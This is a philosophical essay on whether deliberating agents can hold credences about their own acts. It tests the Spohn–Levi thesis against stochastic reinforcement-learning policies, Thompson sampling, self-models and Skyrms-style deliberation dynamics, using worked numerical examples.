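# Do stochastic policies or self-models give artificial agents credences about their own acts?

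## The thesis that a deliberating agent has no credence in its own acts

The no-act-credence thesis in decision theory holds that an agent that is making up its mind has no degree of belief about which of its options it will take, or none that it can rationally have. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn stated it as a principle in 1977. Isaac Levi defended it from the late 1980s onward, and most of the literature discusses it under his slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both wrote about people, or idealised people. Artificial agents are a new kind of case because many of them contain explicit numbers for their own next actions.

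A wheeled robot reaches a T-junction in a corridor. From the camera image, its control program computes two numbers, 0.7 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and turns the robot left if the draw is below 0.7. In 1,000 visits with the same image, the robot turns left about 700 times. An engineer who knows the program should be 70% confident, before each draw, that the robot will turn left. Does the robot also have a credence of 0.7 that it will turn left?

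The answer depends on what a credence is, which here means a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, that responds to evidence and guides choice. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should lower it when the sky clears, and should be more willing to carry an umbrella than someone with a credence of 0.2. A number that no evidence could change, or that no choice depends on, is not a credence in this sense. An option is an act that the agent can perform and is deciding whether to perform. Deliberation is comparing options and settling on one, based on what the agent expects from each and how much it wants those results. An act credence is an agent's credence that it will perform an act it is now deciding whether to perform.

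### Versions of the thesis

The principle first appeared in a technical comparison of decision models, *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977). Spohn required that an adequate model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". Richard Jeffrey's theory breaks this rule because it treats acts, states of the world and consequences all as propositions and assigns a probability to each. Spohn preferred Peter Fishburn's design, in which each act has its own probability distribution over consequences but the acts themselves have no probabilities. By "act" he meant something under the agent's complete control, but only relative to the model, so walking across town counts as an act if the model ignores anything that might prevent it.

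The idea predates the principle. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find it in the work of Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credence in the 1920s. Ramsey observed that a person can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having any definite degree of belief in the act, because whether to act is "not … an intellectual problem" for the person deciding.

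The ban spreads further than it first appears to. If an event E is more likely given act A than without it, then a credence in E fixes a credence in A:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

Suppose the robot reaches its charging dock with probability 0.9 if it turns left and 0.2 if it turns right. Anyone who assigns 0.69 to its reaching the dock thereby assigns (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.7 to the left turn. Spohn accepted the consequence that an agent without probabilities for its acts has no unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on them.

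*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Wlodek Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. On the weak thesis, an agent choosing among options does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of them, and on the strong thesis it assigns them no probabilities at all. Many have accepted the weak thesis, including Jeffrey and the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Only the strong thesis, held mainly by Spohn and Levi, conflicts with the robot's 0.7.

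Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that the weak thesis, put that way, is false. One of his objections is, as he admits, a quibble. An agent choosing between left and right is certain that it will do one or the other, so it does make one prediction with probability 1. His more substantial objection is that a probability of zero does not always rule something out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but a sequence in which it never settles remains possible. Levi therefore asks only that the agent judge every option a serious possibility, meaning one consistent with everything it fully believes.

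For a robot with two options the amendment hardly matters. It matters for a robot that picks a steering angle from a continuous range, because a smooth distribution gives every exact angle a probability of zero. Rabinowicz's wording would then forbid the distribution on a technicality, while Levi's weak thesis would leave it alone. (His strong thesis would still forbid it as a set of credences.)

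The thesis can mean that act credences are impossible or only that they are irrational. Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to suppose that a person has subjective probabilities for things he can bring about as he pleases, which sounds like a claim of impossibility. Levi explicitly claims less. He allows that an agent could coherently assign probabilities to its options while deliberating, but says that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" and that the agent should not also use them as the betting rates from which it calculates expected values. Rabinowicz describes an intermediate reading, on which one part of the mind keeps an estimate of what the agent will do, and another part chooses without access to that estimate.

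One working artificial system with credences about its own acts would refute the claim that such credences are impossible. It would not refute Levi's claim that a deliberating agent should not have them unless the system also chose well and used those credences in choosing.

Nearly all defenders restrict the thesis to acts the agent is now deciding on. Spohn read the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter" as a forecast about circumstances, in which the speaker doubts that the weather will be warm enough or that someone will offer him a thousand marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to wear the shorts, the remark is out of place. Levi let agents predict their own later choices as they predict other people's. Marion Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, likewise argued that Spohn's principle is best read as covering only acts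 the agent can perform now. The exception is Frederic Schick, who extended the weak thesis to options the agent expects to face later.

An example from Rabinowicz shows the problem with extending the thesis to rule out forecasts of later acts. Player X can end a game at once, with 9 points for each side, or pass the move to Y. Y can end it with nothing for either side, or pass the move back to X, who then chooses between nothing for both and 10 for both. Passing is X's best first move only if he expects Y to pass the move back, and Y will do that only if Y expects X to take the 10. X therefore has to predict his own last move. If he cannot, he may well settle for the 9. Any machine that plans several steps ahead is in X's position, so under the extended thesis ordinary planning would be a mistake.

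Present and later acts are harder to separate when the present choice is a resolution. In *Deliberation and prediction*, a 2016 reply to one of the critics below, Katia Vavova imagines someone deciding whether to train for a marathon who has kept past exercise resolutions about 30% of the time. She compares this person with a runner who would certainly train but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the person deciding should not treat the two cases alike, because sticking to the training is up to her and winning the lottery is not. On Vavova's view, a credence about keeping one's own resolution is possible and rational. The person deciding can use it to see that she will need help, but she should not treat it as news about something outside her control.

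The no-act-credence thesis is different from the claim that agents are unpredictable. Amanda Askell's blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the second claim using the example of Bob, who does the opposite of whatever a prediction machine tells him he will do. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob as long as he does not see its output. This limit on prediction applies to outside observers as much as to Bob, and only in some situations, whereas the no-act-credence thesis does not limit what observers can predict.

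### The arguments and the opponents

The thesis rests mainly on three arguments. First, bets are the standard way to measure credence, but a bet on one's own present act cannot measure it, because the bettor can win by choosing accordingly. Second, act credences have no use in choice, because the agent considers how good the results of each act would be, not how likely it is to perform the act. Third, according to the transparency claim, an agent answers the first-person question "what will I do?" by deciding what to do, not by observing itself.

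Rabinowicz accepts much of the betting argument, including the claim that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its present options, but he concludes that an agent can have credences without corresponding betting rates. The decision theorist James Joyce goes further and holds that deliberation requires beliefs about one's own decisions, which tend to be self-fulfilling. Liu and Price consider his disagreement with Levi largely verbal, since Joyce agrees that these beliefs give the agent no reason to act one way or the other.

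Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He points out that people easily compare how likely they are to choose different options. A diner still studying the menu can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Similarly, if someone is torn between two job offers and one dean adds $10,000 to the salary, that person would naturally think this offer has become the more likely choice, even while still deliberating.

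The most recent attack targets the weak thesis. In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) argues that I can be certain what I will decide and still decide it. Her cases rely on testimony. A close friend is sure that I will adopt the child, and I am sure too because I trust the friend. But I have not yet come to see the reasons as my friend says I will, and I still have to make the decision. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to the agent's efforts. The adoption is certain but still depends on my decision. A 30% risk from a genetic condition that nothing can alter is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide about it because it is impervious.

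Levi would answer that an agent who is certain of adopting has no other option left, because an option must be consistent with what the agent fully believes. Hájek finds this use of "option" strained, since a diner who is certain she will choose the red is still able to choose the white. Much of the dispute over the weak thesis depends on what counts as an option. Hieronymi's case stands if options are whatever the agent is able to do. If they are whatever the agent has not yet ruled out, Levi's thesis follows almost by definition and is less of a discovery about deliberation than it seemed.

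### Gaps in credence

Hájek's most systematic objection concerns how an agent's credences change over time. Suppose that in the morning a diner has a credence of 0.5 that she will order red wine that evening. Defenders of the thesis allow this because she is not yet deliberating. On their view, she must lose that credence when she starts to deliberate at seven o'clock, and she gains one close to 1 when she decides a few minutes later.

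The standard Bayesian rule for changing credences, conditionalization, allows neither step. It sets the new credence in a proposition X equal to the old credence in X given the new evidence E, which is P(X & E) / P(E). Nothing the diner learns at seven o'clock could take her from a credence of 0.5 to having none. When she decides, her evidence is that she has chosen red, and if P(E) had no value a moment earlier, the formula gives no new credence. The thesis also conflicts with the Reflection principle, which requires one's current credence to equal the credence one expects to have later. In the morning the diner knows that she will have no credence at seven, so her expected credence is undefined, yet her current credence is 0.5.

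Yang Liu and Huw Price (2019) replied in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps occur in any system that takes time to update, including one that updates by conditionalization. They describe a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. Reporting her credence at three o'clock as 75% would be misleading, but there is no new figure yet. An airport arrivals board is in the same state while its flaps are turning. The trouble with Reflection also recurs. If Marple knows at breakfast that evidence will arrive at lunch and occupy her all afternoon, a literal reading of Reflection would leave her with no credence at breakfast either. Liu and Price conclude that the fault lies in reading these principles as if updating took no time.

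This makes the gaps seem less scandalous, but it doesn't settle whether deliberation has to produce one. Unlike Marple, the diner at seven o'clock has no new evidence. Rabinowicz had already argued that starting to deliberate does nothing to undermine the grounds for the earlier estimate, and asked why the agent should then give it up. Liu and Price acknowledge the difference and use transparency to explain it, so the comparison with Marple cannot support the thesis by itself. They also allow that the old 75% might stay on record, flagged as out of date, and they treat whether to still call it a credence as a matter of terminology. This is a routine design choice in a computer program, which can keep the old value in memory, and even act on it, until the new one is ready.

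Two of their imaginary machines resemble the robot at the junction. Partial Dice Head contains a coin, and moves left on heads and right on tails. While the coin is in the air, the rest of the machine can consider whether the coin is fair, and can hold a credence of 0.5 that it will move left. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its central processor and tosses that. During the toss nothing in the machine can assess evidence, so it has no credence about where it will go. Whether there is a gap here depends on the machine's wiring. The junction robot has a randomiser, as Partial Dice Head does, but the description so far doesn't include a part that considers evidence about the draw.

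### The machines and three possible outcomes

Reinforcement learning could have produced the robot's program. A reinforcement learner is a program that acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that it more often does what earned more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy, like the robot's, gives each action a probability and samples one. These probabilities determine how often the agent takes each action.

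A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, computes a similar list of numbers for text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). This list is its next-token distribution. To write, the system samples one token from the list, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its probabilities begin as forecasts of how human-written documents continue. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding some outputs over others.

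A self-model is a part of a system that predicts what the system itself will do. Suppose an engineer adds a second network to the robot, trained on the log of its past turns, and at the junction this network outputs 0.66 for left. If she resets the policy's probability of turning left from 0.7 to 0.5, the robot immediately starts turning left less often, and the 0.66 is wrong until new logs correct it. If she overwrites the 0.66 instead, the robot turns exactly as before, unless some part of it uses the self-model when choosing. The 0.66 is a self-prediction that evidence can revise, though so far it doesn't guide the robot's behaviour. The policy's 0.7 produces that behaviour, and evidence about the robot's habits changes it only through training.

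Engineers follow something like Spohn's rule when they compute the consequences of actions. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper on using sequence models (the family that includes language models) for control, notes that practitioners who "condition" on an action are choosing one distribution from a family indexed by actions. Spohn took this structure from Fishburn. It assigns probabilities to results given each act, but none to the acts themselves. The paper also warns against letting a system treat its own actions as evidence about the world, since it can learn only from their effects. A reinforcement learner's policy can therefore include a probability of 0.7 for an action without the learner assigning that action any probability when it reasons about results.

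Three outcomes are possible for any such system. The first is that it may not deliberate, in which case the thesis does not apply to it. The junction robot, as described, computes two numbers from an image and then makes a random draw, without comparing the left corridor with the right one. Hájek similarly remarks that a perfectly rational agent that saw instantly which option was best would have no deliberating to do.

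Or the system may both deliberate and have credences about its own acts. It would then be a counterexample to the thesis, at least as a claim about what is possible. This would not require the system to feel anything. People ascribe credences and deliberation to committees and firms, as Hájek notes, and a credence can exist without anyone being aware of it.

The last possibility is that the system deliberates but its number is not a credence, so the thesis stands. The number might be a fact about a component. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) takes this view of players who choose with a randomiser. It holds that the resulting probability is about the randomiser and hardly qualifies as the player's own subjective probability. The number might also be left over from before the deliberation began, or it might measure how strongly the system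 currently leans towards an act.

Only a system that deliberates can count for or against the thesis. A reinforcement learner that has never compared two options is no more evidence about deliberation than a roulette wheel is, however precise its action probabilities are. A system that does not deliberate is easily confused with one whose number is not a credence, because in both cases the robot does not believe to degree 0.7 that it will turn left. For the junction robot, much depends on where the 0.7 came from, since a programmer could have typed it in or training could have produced it through thousands of rewarded and unrewarded turns.

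## What the action probabilities of a trained policy represent

At least three standard algorithms could give the junction robot its 0.7, and the number means something different in each. All three use chance because a reinforcement learner has to explore. If the robot always took the corridor with the better record so far, a couple of unlucky trips down the right-hand corridor could make it stop taking that corridor for good, even if it is the better one.

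### Three sources of the same number

Epsilon-greedy exploration is the crudest method. The learner estimates each action's average reward. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks from all the actions at random. If the engineer sets ε to 0.6 and left has the higher estimate, the robot turns left with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The 0.7 comes from the engineer's setting, and the estimates determine only which corridor gets it. It would be the same whether left looked slightly or enormously better than right.

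A softmax policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ_b e^H(b)

H(a) is the score of action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 1000 to every score changes nothing, as McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) points out. With two actions, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The scores are estimates of reward in some learners and only preferences that training raises or lowers in others. Engineers often divide the scores by a constant called the temperature. The same gap gives left a probability of 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2, although the robot has learned nothing new about the corridors or about itself.

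Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless treats the softmax of an agent's estimated values as a measure of uncertainty about its choice. On a quiet lawn, someone politely asks you to raise your left arm. At the edge of a cliff, someone threatens to push you off unless you raise it. The formula gives about 50% in the first case and perhaps 99% in the second. That is a reasonable measure of how much the options differ in value. But Rehn also applies it to agents that always take the highest-valued option, and such an agent with a gap of 0.85 takes the better option every time, not 70% of the time. The figure also depends on the units of reward. Halve the unit and the gap doubles, which turns 0.7 into 0.84. (Rehn mentions the problem of scale and sets it aside.)

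Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, comes much closer to a credence. The learner has a probability distribution over each action's success rate. Before each move it draws one rate per action from these distributions and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose the robot has succeeded on six of eight trips down the left corridor, has never tried the right one, and began by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that left is better is then exactly 0.7, so the robot turns left with probability 0.7.

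*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It sometimes tries the third action, which could still turn out to be the best, but almost never tries the second. Epsilon-greedy would split its exploratory trials equally among all three.

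*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) states the identity behind these figures:

P(A_t = a) = P(A* = a)

A_t is the action taken at time t, A* is the action that is in fact best, and both probabilities are conditional on the history so far. The propositions "the robot will turn left" and "left is the better corridor" therefore have the same probability, but the learner has a credence only in the second.

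The probability that the robot takes an action can differ from its credence that the action is best. Suppose the robot draws 0.62 for left and 0.81 for right. It is now certain to turn right, but its distributions have not changed, so its credence that left is better is still 0.7. Or suppose the engineer removes the random draw and has the robot take the corridor with the higher average. The averages are 0.7 for left and 0.5 for the untried right, so the robot now turns left every time, but its credence that left is better is still 0.7. Thompson sampling regularly takes actions that are probably not the best, as *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) notes.

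### Learning from reward and learning from observation

REINFORCE is one of the basic rules for training a stochastic policy. After each action, it changes the scores to make that action more probable, and the size of the change is proportional to the reward. If the reward is negative, the change makes the action less probable.

For example, a softmax policy with two actions, A and B, might give A a probability of 0.70 and then sample it. Suppose the step size, which scales every update, is 1, and there is no baseline (a typical reward that many versions of the rule subtract first). The rule multiplies the reward by one minus the sampled action's probability, here 0.3, then adds the result to A's score and subtracts it from B's. A reward of +1 widens the gap between the two scores from 0.85 to 1.45, which raises the probability of A to 0.81. A reward of −1 narrows the gap to 0.25, which lowers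 the probability of A to 0.56.

Now add an observer who sees the actions but not the rewards. The observer's opinion about how often the agent chooses A is a Beta(7,3) distribution, which works like a record of seven As and three Bs and gives 7/10 as the probability that the next action is A. One more A makes this 8/11, or about 0.73, whatever the reward was. The same arithmetic covers the case in which the policy happens to sample B:

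| Action taken | Reward | Policy's new probability of A | Observer's new probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| A | −1 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| B | +1 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| B | −1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The policy's probabilities change with reward, whereas the observer updates on evidence of what the agent did. In the last row, the agent has just done B, yet the policy's probability of doing A next time rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while the observer's estimate falls. With a reward of zero, the policy would not have changed, but the observer would still have counted the action.

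However, an observer who saw the rewards and knew the update rule would ignore the counts and predict A with the policy's own probability, 0.81 or 0.56. The reward can therefore be excellent evidence about what the agent will do, but it is evidence because it changes the agent. The observer has to infer that change, whereas the policy undergoes it without inferring anything.

The two kinds of learning are also closer mathematically than the table suggests. REINFORCE takes the step that a softmax predictor would take to get better at predicting the action it has just seen, and multiplies that step by the reward. If every reward were +1, the policy would learn exactly as a predictor trained on its own actions does. A reward of −1 turns a step towards accurate prediction into a step away from it. (Base language models get the predictor's step alone, and they get it from human text.)

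The softmax probability of A is also not a credence that A is the better action, unlike the corresponding probability in Thompson sampling. Such a credence should not depend on where the engineer sets the zero of the reward scale, but the softmax probability does. Suppose a good result gives a reward of 2 and a bad one 0, instead of +1 and −1. The results carry the same information, but the probability of A now rises to 0.89 after a good result and stays at 0.70 after a bad one. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the rewards would restore the original figures.

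### The other marks of credence

Besides responding to evidence, a credence should have a belief's direction of fit, which means that a mismatch with the facts is an error in the belief. When an agent's conduct doesn't match its intention, the error is in the conduct. Suppose the junction robot's policy gives turning left a probability of 0.7, but the robot turns left only 550 times in 1,000. An observer who had predicted 700 left turns should revise the prediction, but the engineer would leave the 0.7 alone and look for a bug in the random-number generator. In this respect, the action probability resembles an intention more than a belief.

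The test is not decisive, because some philosophers think that an intention is a kind of belief. According to Liu and Price, James Joyce follows David Velleman in treating intentions as beliefs that make themselves true. On this view, an action probability could cause an act and still be a credence that the agent will perform it. But it would also have to function as a belief in some other ways, such as by guiding the agent's other choices.

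In the simplest robot, only the random draw uses the 0.7. If the robot were 70% confident of turning left, it could act on that by calling the lift at the end of the left corridor before it reached the junction. Many learners do use their action probabilities similarly. They estimate how good it is to arrive somewhere by averaging over what the policy would do there. If the chances of reaching the dock are again 0.9 after a left turn and 0.2 after a right, this average is 0.69. At an earlier junction, the robot can compare that figure with its prospects on another route.

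Here the action probability serves as a forecast of the robot's own behaviour, and it guides a choice. But the forecast is about a later act, and nearly all defenders of the no-act-credence thesis allow forecasts of later acts. Once the robot is at the junction, the 0.69 does not help it choose between 0.9 and 0.2.

Coherence is the remaining mark. Action probabilities always add up to 1, but only because the softmax formula divides by the total. A better test is whether they fit with whatever else the agent accepts. Suppose the robot has a separate module that uses old logs to forecast whether it will reach the dock, and this module outputs 0.55. Given the same 0.9 and 0.2, that forecast implies a probability of 0.5 for the left turn, but the policy gives 0.7. A person with both opinions would have to revise one of them. Nothing in the robot reconciles the two numbers, and an engineer who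 noticed the conflict would retrain the forecaster on newer logs rather than lower the policy's probability to 0.5.

It still matters whether training or a programmer supplied the 0.7. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent needs control over what it does and can acquire that control only by learning. His example is a program that responds to an input by taking a random walk through a network until it reaches an action. Rewards adjust the probabilities of the steps. In one game, the program has to block an attacker, and it learns to predict the attacker's direction from an arrow the attacker shows first. The model contains no representation of reasons or intentions. It also need not store an overall probability of moving left, which belongs to what its designers call an "external view of the agent". On Räz's argument, a robot's tendency to turn left could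 be its own if the robot acquired it through training, but not if a programmer typed in the number. The argument is about control and doesn't make the tendency a belief.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue along similar lines about intent. A model-free agent learns by trial and error without a model of the world. Once trained, it looks up its action or draws one from a distribution. Ashton and Franklin accept that this involves no reflection, but they compare it to human habit and conclude that the agent can still have intent. If they are right, such an agent can act with intent without deliberating at the time, so its action probabilities could not test a thesis about deliberation.

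### Subjective probability as a propensity to sample

Thomas Icard's account of subjective probability seems to undermine this separation of credences from tendencies to act. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, he argues that many of a person's subjective probabilities are the brain's propensities to generate some possibilities more often than others when it simulates a situation.

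Icard illustrates this with a small network for guessing what is in a room. It has five nodes, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and each node switches on or off at random with a probability that depends on the others. The network generates a chair 81% of the time when the window and lamp are fixed on, and 24% of the time when the stove and sink are fixed on, though it stores neither number. For Icard, such propensities count as subjective probabilities if they capture how plausible things look from the agent's viewpoint, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide choice, even if the agent can't introspect them.

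The junction robot has a propensity of 0.7 to generate "left". Experience shaped this propensity, which guides what the robot does. Icard's thesis is that some objective facts about mechanisms are subjective probabilities, so pointing out that the propensity is an objective fact about a mechanism does not answer him.

In Icard's main decision rule, the agent samples several possible states of the world, adds up how good each action would be across them, and takes the action with the highest total. With a single sample, this rule is Thompson sampling. The robot samples one way the corridors might be and does whatever would be best if they were like that. So Icard's account does give a Thompson sampler a credence of 0.7, but it is a credence that left is the better corridor, not that the robot will go left.

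The number of samples shows why this is different from a credence about the act. Suppose someone has to guess which of two events will happen next, and their internal model generates the first event 70% of the time. If they guess from one sample, they name the first event 70% of the time. If they take the majority of three samples, they name it 78% of the time, and with very many samples, almost always. Their credence in the event stays at 0.7 throughout. Icard notes that people asked to guess the colour of a die with five red faces and one green say red every time, not five times in six. He uses this as an example of people probably not sampling, but it also shows that someone can have a credence of 5/6 and an action probability of 1.

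An experiment on monkeys that Icard discusses has the same structure. Yang and Shadlen (2007) showed monkeys a series of shapes, each of which was evidence that a reward was on the left or on the right. After each shape, the firing of certain neurons tracked the logarithm of the odds that the reward was on one side rather than the other. The firing also predicted which way the monkeys would look, but the evidence it tracked was about where the reward was, not about the monkeys' habits.

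The junction robot carries out whatever it samples. Icard's third condition requires a probability to be combined with desirability, but nothing does this with the robot's 0.7, because REINFORCE has already built the rewards into it. Icard does tolerate a good deal of mixing between desire and probability. He discusses the proposal that someone who meets a snake on a path imagines a dangerous snake far more often than the evidence warrants, because a mistake would do so much harm. He is inclined to count the inflated figure as the person's real state of uncertainty, so the influence of reward on a number does not by itself disqualify it as a credence. But the inflated figure is still about the snake, and the person still has to decide what to do.

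Icard mentions in passing a design that comes closer to a credence about the act. In "planning as inference", a model generates actions along with their results, and the agent infers which action it probably took, supposing that things went well. If the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each turn and gives success a probability of 0.7 on the left and 0.3 on the right, then the probability of having turned left, given success, is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. A robot that samples from this distribution turns left 70% of the time. Its model does contain a probability for its own act, but this is the initial 0.5, a placeholder that forecasts the robot's behavior poorly. The 0.7 is conditional on success.

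One could still call any propensity to act a credence, but even a roulette wheel would then count as having credences about its own behavior. Liu and Price observe that the no-act-credence thesis is trivially false if "credence" is defined that broadly.

### Choosing a lottery and predicting its result

Liu and Price's two imaginary machines help to distinguish randomising from self-prediction. One of them, Partial Dice Head, has a coin inside it and can do both at once. Its credence about its next move is separate from the coin's chance of heads. Suppose it moves left on heads, and wear has given the coin a 0.7 chance of heads without the machine noticing. Its propensity to move left is then 0.7, but its credence that it will move left is 0.5. A record of past tosses should change that credence without affecting the coin. When the coin lands, the machine learns which way it is about to move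 and can update immediately. An agent that randomises can therefore have a credence about what it will do, provided that some part of it considers the evidence.

Total Dice Head tosses its own processor, so it has no such credence during the toss, but a spare processor would let it have one. Liu and Price use this machine to describe one way in which the thesis might be true of people. If choosing takes up the attention needed to weigh evidence about the choice, people have no act credences while they choose, but only because of how human minds happen to work. Liu and Price think transparency gives the thesis a deeper basis. Neither machine illustrates this basis, because neither decides where to go by considering reasons for going there.

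Some agents do choose to randomise. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, describes such an agent as choosing from Δ(A), the set of all probability distributions, or lotteries, over its possible acts A. In standard decision theory, there is little point in randomising, because the expected value of a lottery is a weighted average of the values of the acts and so cannot be higher than the value of the best act. For example, the robot reaches its dock 69% of the time if it turns left with probability 0.7, and 90% of the time if it always turns left. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, also finds it hard to justify choosing at random without accepting awkward consequences.

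Icard's more interesting exception is an agent with limited memory. A driver will pass 35 stop signs, and each time she fails to stop there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching. A ticket costs her 20 units, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, but she cannot remember what she did at earlier signs. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 is better than always stopping or always skipping.

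The 0.1 is part of what she decides when she settles on this policy. She can also have a credence of 0.1 that she will skip the next sign, because she knows how her randomising device works. The two numbers agree only as long as the device works as she thinks it does. If she learns that someone has replaced it with a fair coin, she has still decided on 0.1, but she should now expect to skip the next sign with a probability of 0.5.

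Her prediction is compatible with the no-act-credence thesis. For Spohn, an act is something under the agent's complete control, and she has handed control over stopping or skipping to the device. While she was deciding, her options were lotteries, and under the thesis she had no credence about which lottery she would choose. If she looked at the device's result and wondered whether to obey it, the thesis would again apply to stopping and skipping, and she could no longer use the device's 0.1 as the probability that she would skip.

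Training set the junction robot's action probabilities over thousands of updates. At the junction, the robot does not compare these probabilities with alternatives or reconsider the action it samples. A more elaborate robot might compare turning left with probability 0.7 with turning left with probability 0.5, and choose between them based on their expected results. That robot would be deliberating, but the 0.7 would be part of the description of one of its options, not its degree of belief that it will choose that option.

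## Deliberation modelled as a gradual shift in act probabilities

Some philosophers model deliberation as a gradual change in probabilities, much as a policy changes in training. In their models, a person making up her mind has a probability for each option, the probabilities shift as she thinks, and she has decided once one of them reaches 1. If those probabilities are credences, a learner whose action probabilities shift in the same way may have act credences too.

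### Death in Damascus

Brian Skyrms worked out the standard model in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). An undecided agent's "state of indecision" is a list of probabilities, one for each act. The value of the status quo is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by these probabilities. In each round, the agent recalculates the expected utilities and shifts probability towards acts that beat the status quo. *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) gives the exact condition that the rule for shifting probability must meet, which is that it may raise an act's probability only if the act is better than the status quo, and must raise the total probability of all such acts. Deliberation ends at an equilibrium, where another round would change nothing.

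In most decisions, the agent calculates the expected utilities once and chooses the best act. Skyrms had in mind cases in which the agent's own inclinations are evidence about the world, so each shift in inclination changes the evidence and the agent has to calculate again.

Harper and Allan Gibbard introduced such a case in the 1970s. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already picked a city, using a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. Suppose escaping is worth 20 to him and meeting Death is worth 10. Suppose also that his credence that Death will be in a given city always equals his credence that he will be there himself.

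He starts out 70% confident that he will go to Aleppo, so he is also 70% confident that Death is there. Going to Aleppo is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, and staying is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17. The status quo is worth 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 17 = 14.2. One of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin dynamic, multiplies each act's probability by its utility and divides by this average:

new p = p × U(act) / U(status quo)

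The probability of Aleppo falls to 0.7 × 13 / 14.2, or about 0.64. Death is now a little less likely to be in Aleppo, so the two cities are closer in value and the next shift is smaller.

| Round | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
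| 3 | 0.57 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Each round removes roughly a third of the remaining distance to 0.50. There the man stays, with no reason to prefer either city.

Levi's charge that act credences are a useless epiphenomenon looks weak here. The man needs a credence about where Death is, and his only evidence is what he himself is likely to do. He uses his act credence as evidence about Death's location, and never reasons that he should go to Aleppo because he probably will.

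It is less clear whether 0.70, 0.64 and 0.60 are credences. If we subtract 10 from both payoffs, so that escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0, the man's preferences and evidence stay the same, but the rule now takes him from 0.70 to 0.50 in a single round (0.7 × 3 / 4.2). The result depends on the zero of the utility scale, as it did for the policy that REINFORCE trained. Other rules avoid this defect but still need a step size, which the man's evidence doesn't determine. The resting point is more robust. Harper reports that an equilibrium for one rule that seeks the good is an equilibrium for all of them.

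Harper also found the Darwin dynamic strangely slow. In one of his games, a player chooses between a payoff of 0.5 and a payoff of 1 once the opponent's reply is certain. The probability of the better move climbs from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8, 0.889 and 0.941, and it is still short of 1 after eight rounds, although the player learns nothing after the first round. Harper concludes that the rule needs a shortcut. A person who saw that 1 is more than 0.5 would be certain at once which move she was going to make, so the slow climb looks more like a habit gaining strength than like deliberation.

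Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defines an act's probability as the agent's credence that she will choose it at the end of deliberation. But a man who knows the rule can see that his deliberation is heading for 0.50, so it is unclear why his credence should be 0.64 now. Huttegger answers that shifting towards the currently better act makes sense if the agent takes the current utilities as her best estimates of the final ones. After two rounds in Damascus, however, the current utilities are no longer sensible estimates.

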